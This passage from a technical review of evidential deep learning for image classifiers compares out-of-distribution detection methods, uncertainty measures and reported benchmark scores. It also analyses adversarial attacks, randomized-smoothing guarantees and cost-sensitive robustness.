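Shen and colleagues compare EDL with energy-based detection, an earlier technique that trains softmax networks to assign low energy to familiar inputs and high energy to outliers. An input's energy is the negative logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits. The strength of a Dirichlet distribution is a sum of the same kind, so training for high strength on familiar inputs is training for low energy. To test whether the Dirichlet mathematics matters, they replaced the EDL loss with a squared error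 between log α_k and a fixed target, log(1 + 1/λ) for the true class and zero for the others. Detection was about as good as before. It also improved steadily as they reduced λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raised the target strength for familiar images.

The comparison is incomplete for standard EDL, which lacks the term that energy-based training uses to raise the energy of outliers. The strength may or may not be lower for inputs far from the training data. On a toy problem with three clusters of points in the plane, a network trained with expected cross-entropy and a KL penalty failed to distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them. The same method separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.975. Some property of image networks must lower the strength on SVHN, perhaps the tendency to revert to a constant output that Kang and colleagues observed, but the loss does not guarantee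 this.

### Training on outliers

The most direct remedy is to include unfamiliar inputs in training. Prior Networks, a method from 2018, use a target of 1 + ν for the true class and 1 for every other class on familiar images, with ν set to 100 or 1,000. On unfamiliar images, the target is 1 for every class, so the network learns to output no evidence for any class.

Training with outliers works only if later unfamiliar inputs resemble them, or if the network generalises from them. Shen and colleagues trained a later version of the method on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers. Its AUROC was 0.73 on SVHN and 0.74 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Standard EDL, trained without outliers, scored 0.96 and 0.86. The architecture was part of the problem, since detection improved without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features using the statistics of the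 current batch. A generative model could produce synthetic outliers near the training data, which would avoid the need to collect them, but it would still be uncertain whether they covered the unfamiliar inputs that came later.

Outlier training is easy to combine with a cost matrix if the costs are introduced afterward. EDL(p) could start from a frozen Prior Network and train the second head as before. The designer could also train the second head on the outliers, but only if they could specify the cost of classifying a letter as a 2 or a 9.

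### Counting nearby training data

Carlotti and colleagues' own method, DIP-EDL, estimates the missing count directly. One model learns the class probabilities p_k(x), and another learns the density of the training inputs, meaning how common inputs like x are. With n training examples and one prior count per class, the Dirichlet parameters are

α_k = 1 + n × density(x) × p_k(x)

The product of n and the density serves as a local count of the training examples near x. Suppose a two-class model predicts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the local count is 100, the parameters are (91, 11) and the vacuity is 0.02. If the local count is 0.5, the parameters are (1.45, 1.05), the vacuity is 0.8 and the predicted probabilities become 0.58 and 0.42. When both models converge to the truth, the Dirichlet distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities as n grows, as Bengs and colleagues required.

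For CIFAR-10, the density model was a set of Gaussian distributions fitted to 640 features from a large image network. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones was 0.900 against CIFAR-100 and 0.966 against SVHN. Removing the density model reduced both values to about 0.50, which is chance level, while removing the classifier left them almost unchanged. Detection therefore comes from the density model, and the Dirichlet distribution turns that model's output into class probabilities.

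That conversion is also partly arbitrary. A density is an amount per unit of volume, so it depends on the units of the features. Doubling the numerical value of all 640 features divides the density by 2^640. A constant factor like this doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so it doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes every vacuity and every prediction. DIP-EDL has a scale parameter for the density, and its role is similar to that of λ in standard EDL, although Carlotti and colleagues report that their results are robust to imprecise density estimates.

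The scale matters most with a cost matrix. Suppose a digit classifier is sure an unfamiliar letter is a 9, and the MNIST costs from the earlier experiments apply. The minimum-expected-cost rule chooses "2", the default, if the local count is below 2, and "9" only if the count exceeds 80. In between, it chooses a digit from 3 to 8. Multiplying the density by 50 could therefore change a cautious decision into the one with the highest cost. With a sensible scale, though, DIP-EDL works well with misclassification costs, because it can use any classifier whose loss recovers the true class probabilities, and the rule can then apply the costs. An ordinary cross-entropy classifier meets this condition, but riskEDL does not.

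Posterior Networks, an earlier density method, multiply the number of training examples in each class by the density of that class in a learned feature space. This fails if the feature extractor maps unfamiliar images to the same place as familiar ones. Shen and colleagues trained such a network with only two features so they could plot them. The density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the feature extractor placed the unfamiliar images among the familiar ones. DIP-EDL for CIFAR-10 also relies on learned features, although it has many more.

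A harder test used spectra from the LAMOST telescope. The networks learned to tell galaxies from quasars, and stars were the unfamiliar class. DIP-EDL had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.74 for an ensemble and 0.49 for standard EDL. All three classes share many spectral features, and there were few training examples for estimating a density.

### A more flexible output distribution

Yoon and Kim, who develop EDL methods, respond to the critics by replacing the Dirichlet distribution. Their method, F-EDL, outputs the usual parameters α, a probability vector p and a positive number τ. Together these define a mixture of K Dirichlet distributions, in which component k has weight p_k and adds τ to α_k.

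The mixture can represent a kind of doubt that a single Dirichlet distribution cannot. With α = (1, 1, 1), p = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and τ = 20, half of the weight is on (21, 1, 1) and half on (1, 21, 1). This represents the belief that the input is either almost certainly class 1 or almost certainly class 2. The Dirichlet distribution (11, 11, 1) has the same mean but represents the belief that the two classes are about equally likely for inputs of this kind. For an ambiguous digit that looked like both a 7 and a 9, F-EDL produced a distribution with separate peaks, while standard EDL gave high confidence to a single class.

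Yoon and Kim also repeated the test with CIFAR-10 training sets ranging from 500 to 50,000 images. F-EDL's average epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, whereas standard EDL's showed no consistent trend. This answers the empirical complaint that the uncertainty does not fall, but not the theoretical one, because F-EDL minimises an expected squared error, to which Jensen's inequality still applies. The best output is still a single point at every sample size, and a label cannot show whether the mixture or the single Dirichlet distribution in the example is right. The decline must come from other parts of the training, such as F-EDL's limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. Yoon and Kim describe the improvement as empirical and acknowledge that F-EDL still depends on external regularisation and does not fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

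F-EDL has an unexpected similarity to the cost-aware classifier. Its predicted probability for class k is

(α_k + τ p_k) / (α_1 + … + α_K + τ)

If τ equals K and the evidence c replaces α, this is the mean of Dirichlet(c + γ), with K p_k as the prior counts. However, F-EDL trains p to match the labels and learns the total τ for each input, so the minimum-expected-cost rule is easy to apply to its predictions. Training p on costs instead would recreate the second head of Sensoy and colleagues without its limit of K counts. A large enough τ could then outweigh any class's lead in evidence, which could help or hurt.

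### Ensembles

An ensemble trains several networks separately and uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. This approach comes close to the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, particularly if each network sees a different sample of the data. Shen and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each with 80% of the training images, and trained an ordinary classifier on each. They then distilled the ensemble into one evidential network by training it to reproduce the spread of the 100 predictions. This network's uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and it needed only one pass to process a new input.

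The method is consistent with the impossibility result because the evidential network learns from probability vectors instead of labels. Its drawback is having to train 100 classifiers, and using fewer made detection worse. It also assumes, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, that networks trained on enough data will agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones. But networks with the same architecture can make the same mistakes, as in the iris example of Ulmer and colleagues.

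Misclassification costs present no difficulty here, because a user can average the predictions of all members and apply the minimum-expected-cost rule once. The user can still use the members' disagreement to decide when to ask a specialist. The main experiments by Shen, Carlotti, Yoon and their co-authors measure accuracy, calibration and detection without a cost matrix, so they do not show which remedy leads to decisions with the lowest misclassification cost.

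### Which measure of uncertainty?

A Dirichlet distribution offers several numbers to rank inputs by. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the probability vectors in the distribution. Another option, which Yoon and Kim adapt for F-EDL, is the sum of the variances of all class probabilities. For three classes, the measures compare as follows, with entropies in nats:

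| Parameters | Vacuity | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information | Sum of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.265 | 0.167 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.028 | 0.004 |

Unlike entropy, the other three measures separate the first two rows, but they give conflicting results for the last two, which have equal strength. The sum of variances is five times larger when the classes overlap, so it partly measures ambiguity.

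Jürgens and colleagues find little consistency in how researchers choose a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Only one of the 16 methods they survey uses the same quantity for this measure and in its training penalty. The choice of measure had a modest effect in Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. For standard EDL on SVHN, AUROC was 0.962 with mutual information and 0.965 with the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. For the outlier-trained network, the corresponding values were 0.726 and 0.776.

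The choice of measure also depends on what the user wants to detect. Yoon and Kim use epistemic uncertainty to find unfamiliar images and aleatoric uncertainty to find likely errors, since a familiar but ambiguous digit often causes mistakes. When misclassification costs are unequal, Chow's rule flags high-cost errors better than any measure in the table, but the user still needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

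### Recent scores and the 0.99 of 2021

Recent detection scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10 vary widely, even for the same method:

| Source | Method | Network | Metric | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Standard EDL | VGG-16 | AUROC | – | 0.962 |
| Shen | Distilled ensemble | VGG-16 | AUROC | – | 0.972 |
| Carlotti | Standard EDL | uncertain | AUROC | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Carlotti | Re-EDL | uncertain | AUROC | 0.860 | 0.910 |
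| Carlotti | Posterior Network | uncertain | AUROC | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Carlotti | Ensemble | uncertain | AUROC | 0.907 | 0.963 |
| Carlotti | DIP-EDL | WideResNet-28-10 | AUROC | 0.900 | 0.966 |
| Yoon and Kim | Standard EDL | VGG-16 | AUPR | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Yoon and Kim | F-EDL | VGG-16 | AUPR | 0.884 | 0.912 |

VGG-16 and WideResNet-28-10 are image networks much larger than LeNet. Shen and colleagues list VGG-16 and ResNet-18 for their two data sets, apparently in that order. Carlotti and colleagues list WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, but the lower accuracy of their evidential baselines suggests that these may have used a smaller network. If so, DIP-EDL's advantage over them could be partly due to its architecture.

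The AUPR values are not directly comparable, because Yoon and Kim treat familiar images as the positive class, whereas Carlotti and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as positive. With the density model removed, DIP-EDL ranked the SVHN images at random and still had an AUPR of 0.72, because most of the test images were unfamiliar. If familiar images were the positive class, random ranking would give a much lower AUPR.

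Standard EDL scores 0.96 on SVHN in Shen and colleagues' study and 0.75 in Carlotti and colleagues'. Shen and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.0001, which should help detection according to their analysis, and stopped training when validation results no longer improved. Carlotti and colleagues' score had a standard deviation of 0.15 over four runs. A single score for standard EDL is therefore hard to interpret without the penalty weight and the spread between runs.

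In 2021, Sensoy and colleagues reported an unusually high AUROC of 0.99 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Their LeNet was about 75% accurate on CIFAR-10, whereas the best recent networks in the table are about 95% accurate and reach an AUROC of only 0.91.

The 2021 test left out misclassified familiar images, but this does not explain the gap. If those images were indistinguishable from unfamiliar ones, leaving them out would raise the scores of the ensemble and DIP-EDL to about 0.92. Even if every misclassified image looked more unfamiliar than every CIFAR-100 image, neither score could exceed 0.95. A small network would have to separate two similar collections of photographs better than much larger networks do.

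One possible explanation is a lucky run. Another is that the experiment prepared the two collections differently. For example, if the code scaled CIFAR-100's pixel values differently, the network could respond to the scaling rather than to anything unfamiliar in the pictures. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Running the original network several times on all test images from both collections, prepared identically, would distinguish between them.

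## Does it withstand deliberately altered inputs?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause an error. An altered image usually looks the same to a person. Researchers limit the size of the change, for example to at most ε per pixel, and search for the most harmful change within that limit. Even a rare weakness can matter, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the network fails, whereas an out-of-distribution input, such as a letter given to a digit classifier, arrives by accident.

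An attacker can alter an input to change an evidential classifier's predicted class or its uncertainty, and the most dangerous result is a wrong class with low uncertainty. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), an attacker may raise the uncertainty so that the system rejects ordinary cases until it is of little use, or lower it so that the system accepts doubtful cases that a person should have checked.

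### The 2018 experiment

Sensoy and colleagues tested standard EDL with the fast gradient sign method, which changes all the pixels in one step in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. They used MNIST digits and five categories of CIFAR-10, with a range of perturbation sizes ε, and computed the changes separately for each network from its own weights. They compared EDL with an ordinary softmax network, several Bayesian networks and a dropout network, which averages predictions over random subsets of its units. They left out an ensemble because its training had already included adversarial examples.

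The results appear as curves, without a table of values. On the digits, the dropout network was the most accurate, but it was also confident when it was wrong. Standard EDL had high entropy on its wrong predictions. On the CIFAR-10 categories, standard EDL was again more uncertain about its errors than the other networks.

High entropy prevents harm if the user withholds uncertain predictions. But the attacker can still stop the system from answering, and might find a different alteration that produces a wrong prediction with low entropy. The 2018 attack did not search for such an alteration because it was designed only to change the predicted class.

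The activation function may also have favoured EDL. With ReLU, a clearly recognised digit can have negative logits for all the wrong classes, so the gradient through their evidence is zero. A single attack step would then only reduce the evidence for the true class, which raises the entropy. With softmax cross-entropy, the same step also raises the logits of the wrong classes. If the experiment computed gradients through the evidence, part of EDL's advantage came from a weaker attack, and an attacker could strengthen it by using the gradients of the logits instead.

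### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which changes the input in many small steps while keeping the total change within a fixed radius. They tested standard EDL, Posterior Networks, Prior Networks and a network distilled from an ensemble. They give the loss for standard EDL as the expected squared error, without the KL penalty.

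On unaltered images, uncertainty was a good guide to which predictions were correct, but it became much less reliable under attack for all four models. Another test was whether uncertainty could separate altered CIFAR-10 images from the originals when the attack targeted the class. For standard EDL, AUPR was 0.484 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.425 at a radius of 4. For the Posterior Network, it fell from 0.634 to 0.312.

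If the test used equal numbers of altered and original images, random ranking would give 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking would give 0.307. The Posterior Network was therefore more certain about nearly all the heavily altered images than about the originals. Standard EDL scored closer to chance, but the rise in uncertainty that looked promising in 2018 did not reveal this attack.

Other attacks targeted the uncertainty directly. Kopetzki and colleagues altered either familiar CIFAR-10 images to make them look unfamiliar, or unfamiliar SVHN images to make them look familiar. The AUPR for separating the two collections, with the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution as the uncertainty value, was:

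| Model | No attack | Familiar altered, radius 0.2 | Familiar altered, radius 0.5 | Unfamiliar altered, radius 0.2 | Unfamiliar altered, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EDL | 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.217 | 0.465 | 0.346 |
| Posterior Network | 0.818 | 0.472 | 0.224 | 0.407 | 0.233 |
| Prior Network | 0.544 | 0.300 | 0.179 | 0.307 | 0.195 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.828 | 0.592 | 0.289 | 0.572 | 0.208 |

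At larger radii, several AUPR values stop falling at 0.154. A completely reversed ranking would score 0.154 if the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (the familiar ones) were the positive class and the 26,032 SVHN test images were the negative class. A random ranking would then score about 0.28. The paper describes the unfamiliar images as the positive class, but then no ranking could score below about 0.51. If the CIFAR-10 images are the positive class, standard EDL was worse than chance at a radius of 0.5 when the attack altered familiar images. It withstood the attack better than the other models when unfamiliar images were altered, but at a radius of 1 it was also at chance.

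The main exception was the Posterior Network on a table of sensor readings, where it detected attacks on the predicted class with an AUPR of 0.99 at the largest radius. Small changes still went undetected. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that the network's density model works better on tabular data. A large change can move such an input far from the training data, where the density is low.

### Does robust training help?

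Adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, made these models' predicted classes more robust but did not help any of the models detect attacks on those classes.

To test the uncertainty without relying on a particular attack, Kopetzki and colleagues used randomized smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change smaller than

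R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and R is a Euclidean distance. In practice, the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability.

Here the two possible answers were "familiar" and "unfamiliar", according to whether the uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The following percentages of images received the correct answer with a guarantee, for standard EDL:

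| Added to the training data | Familiar, σ = 0.1 | Unfamiliar, σ = 0.1 | Familiar, σ = 0.2 | Unfamiliar, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 48.1 |
| Random noise | 58.9 | 92.9 | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| Attacks on the class | 29.4 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 8.4 |
| Attacks on the uncertainty | 38.6 | 77.9 | 22.6 | 91.8 |

Training on attacked images mostly raised the score on either familiar or unfamiliar images and lowered it on the other. The two scores need to be read together, because a classifier that calls every image unfamiliar scores perfectly on the unfamiliar ones. For standard EDL, training with random noise gave the best balance between the two, perhaps because the test adds the same kind of noise.

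A guarantee can also apply to a wrong answer. With σ = 0.1, training on class attacks increased the share of images with a guaranteed wrong answer from 43.0% to 68.3%. Kopetzki and colleagues consider these cases worse than adversarial examples, since no small change to the image would correct the mistake.

In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) similarly found that adversarial training had only a minor effect. They reported a significant improvement from median smoothing, which replaces a network's output with the median of its outputs over many noisy copies of the input.

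*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* argues more optimistically, from theory and experiments, that defending the predicted class also makes uncertainty estimates more trustworthy under common attacks. The experiments used published classifiers from RobustBench, a public benchmark of attack-resistant models, so they do not directly contradict the results for Dirichlet networks. In a softmax network, the class and the entropy both depend on differences between logits, so protecting one may well protect the other, whereas the strength of a Dirichlet distribution can change without changing the class. This does not fully explain the different results, because training against attacks on the differential entropy also failed to protect both groups.

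A classifier that can refuse to answer needs a robustness guarantee that covers refusals. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, derive two such guarantees. The first gives a radius around an input within which the class stays the same and the uncertainty stays low, which protects against attacks that force refusals. The second gives a radius within which the classifier either keeps its class or reports high uncertainty, which protects against attacks that cause confident errors.

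Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that the classifier confidently labels 80% of the noisy copies of a scan "tumour", is uncertain about 15% and confidently labels 5% "healthy". Putting the percentages for "tumour" and uncertain into the formula gives a radius of 0.47, within which the answer stays a confident "tumour". Using the percentages for "tumour" and "healthy" instead gives a radius of 0.62, within which the classifier avoids a confident error. On CIFAR-10, Däubener and colleagues found that the radius for avoiding confident errors was up to 20.93% larger than the radius for a classifier that cannot refuse. Their method works with any score that tends to be high for wrong predictions, so a user could apply it to vacuity or to the expected cost of the best decision.

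### An attacker prefers the costliest error

Average misclassification costs on ordinary test images are a poor guide to the cost of an attack. Under the MNIST costs, an attacker who wants to cause harm would try to make the classifier mistake a 0 for a 9, which has a cost of 81. The attacker's motives also matter. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) point out that disguising a malicious program as a harmless one is a more serious attack than the reverse.

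They therefore train a network to resist the confusions that have a cost. For each image and each wrong class, their method computes a lower bound on the true class's logit lead under any permitted change. A positive bound proves that no such change can make the wrong class overtake the true one. An image counts as robust if the bounds are positive for all wrong classes with a non-zero cost. For example, if only "healthy" has a cost for a malignant scan, the scan could count as robust even if an attacker might turn "malignant" into "suspicious".

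The training loss adds a penalty to cross-entropy that increases with the cost of each confusion the method cannot rule out. Zhang and Evans compared this with training that treats all confusions equally. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The percentages of relevant test images without a guarantee were:

| Confusions with a cost | Equal treatment | Cost-sensitive |
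|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 read as 9 | 10.08 | 1.02 |
| MNIST, any other digit read as 1 | 2.23 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, any odd digit misread | 14.45 | 9.97 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicle taken for animal | 12.07 | 8.00 |
| CIFAR-10, animal taken for vehicle | 16.67 | 7.42 |

The gains were generally larger when fewer types of misclassification had a cost. Accuracy on unaltered digits hardly changed, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved. An image without a guarantee may still be robust, because the bound is conservative.

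Zhang and Evans also used numerical costs. In one task, reading a digit too high cost the square of the difference and reading it too low cost nothing. The average "robust cost" fell from 2.245 to 0.947. In another, mistaking a CIFAR-10 vehicle for an animal cost ten times as much as mistaking it for another vehicle, and the average fell from 4.183 to 3.095. Robust cost adds up the costs of all the wrong classes that the method cannot rule out for an image. An attacker can cause only one of those errors at a time, so the measure can overstate the worst-case cost. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their method works only for small networks and simple limits on the attacker.

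Randomized smoothing can give a similar guarantee for a single entry of the cost matrix. Suppose that σ is again 0.5 and that the classifier labels the noisy copies of a scan "malignant" in 80% of cases, "suspicious" in 19% and "healthy" in 1%. The guaranteed radius is 0.43 against any change of class but 0.79 against a change to "healthy". The error with the highest cost may therefore be much harder to cause than the easiest error.

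### Misleading evidence and the cost-aware decision

Both cost-aware evidential papers leave tests on adversarial inputs to future work. In 2024, Sensoy and colleagues listed robustness to attacks among the further requirements a risk-aware classifier might have to meet. Training with costs alone is unlikely to make a classifier robust. Zhang and Evans found that standard cost-sensitive classifiers are ineffective against attackers. The riskEDL loss penalises evidence for costly wrong classes on the training images, but not on altered versions of them.

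The cost-trained prior should help against an attack that only removes evidence. If an altered digit produces no evidence and the second head still defaults to "2", the worst error is classifying a 9 as a 2, which has a misclassification cost of 7. On CIFAR-10, defaulting to a vehicle avoids the error with the highest assigned cost, classifying a vehicle as an animal. But the prior counts also depend on the image, so an attacker might be able to change the default too.

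An attack that adds evidence is more serious, because a lead of more than K units of evidence overrides the cost prior. If an attacker removes all the evidence for a 0 and creates evidence for "9" alone, just over 10 units make the cost-aware classifier output "9", compared with just over 80 for standard EDL with the minimum-expected-cost rule.

That difference may be small in practice. With the exponential activation, 10 units of evidence correspond to a logit of 2.3 and 80 units to a logit of 4.4, so the attacker only has to raise the logit by about 2. A vacuity check is a similar obstacle. At 11 units of false evidence the vacuity is still 0.48, so a system that refuses to answer when vacuity is above 0.1 would stop the attack. But the attacker can pass this check with just over 90 units, a logit of about 4.5.
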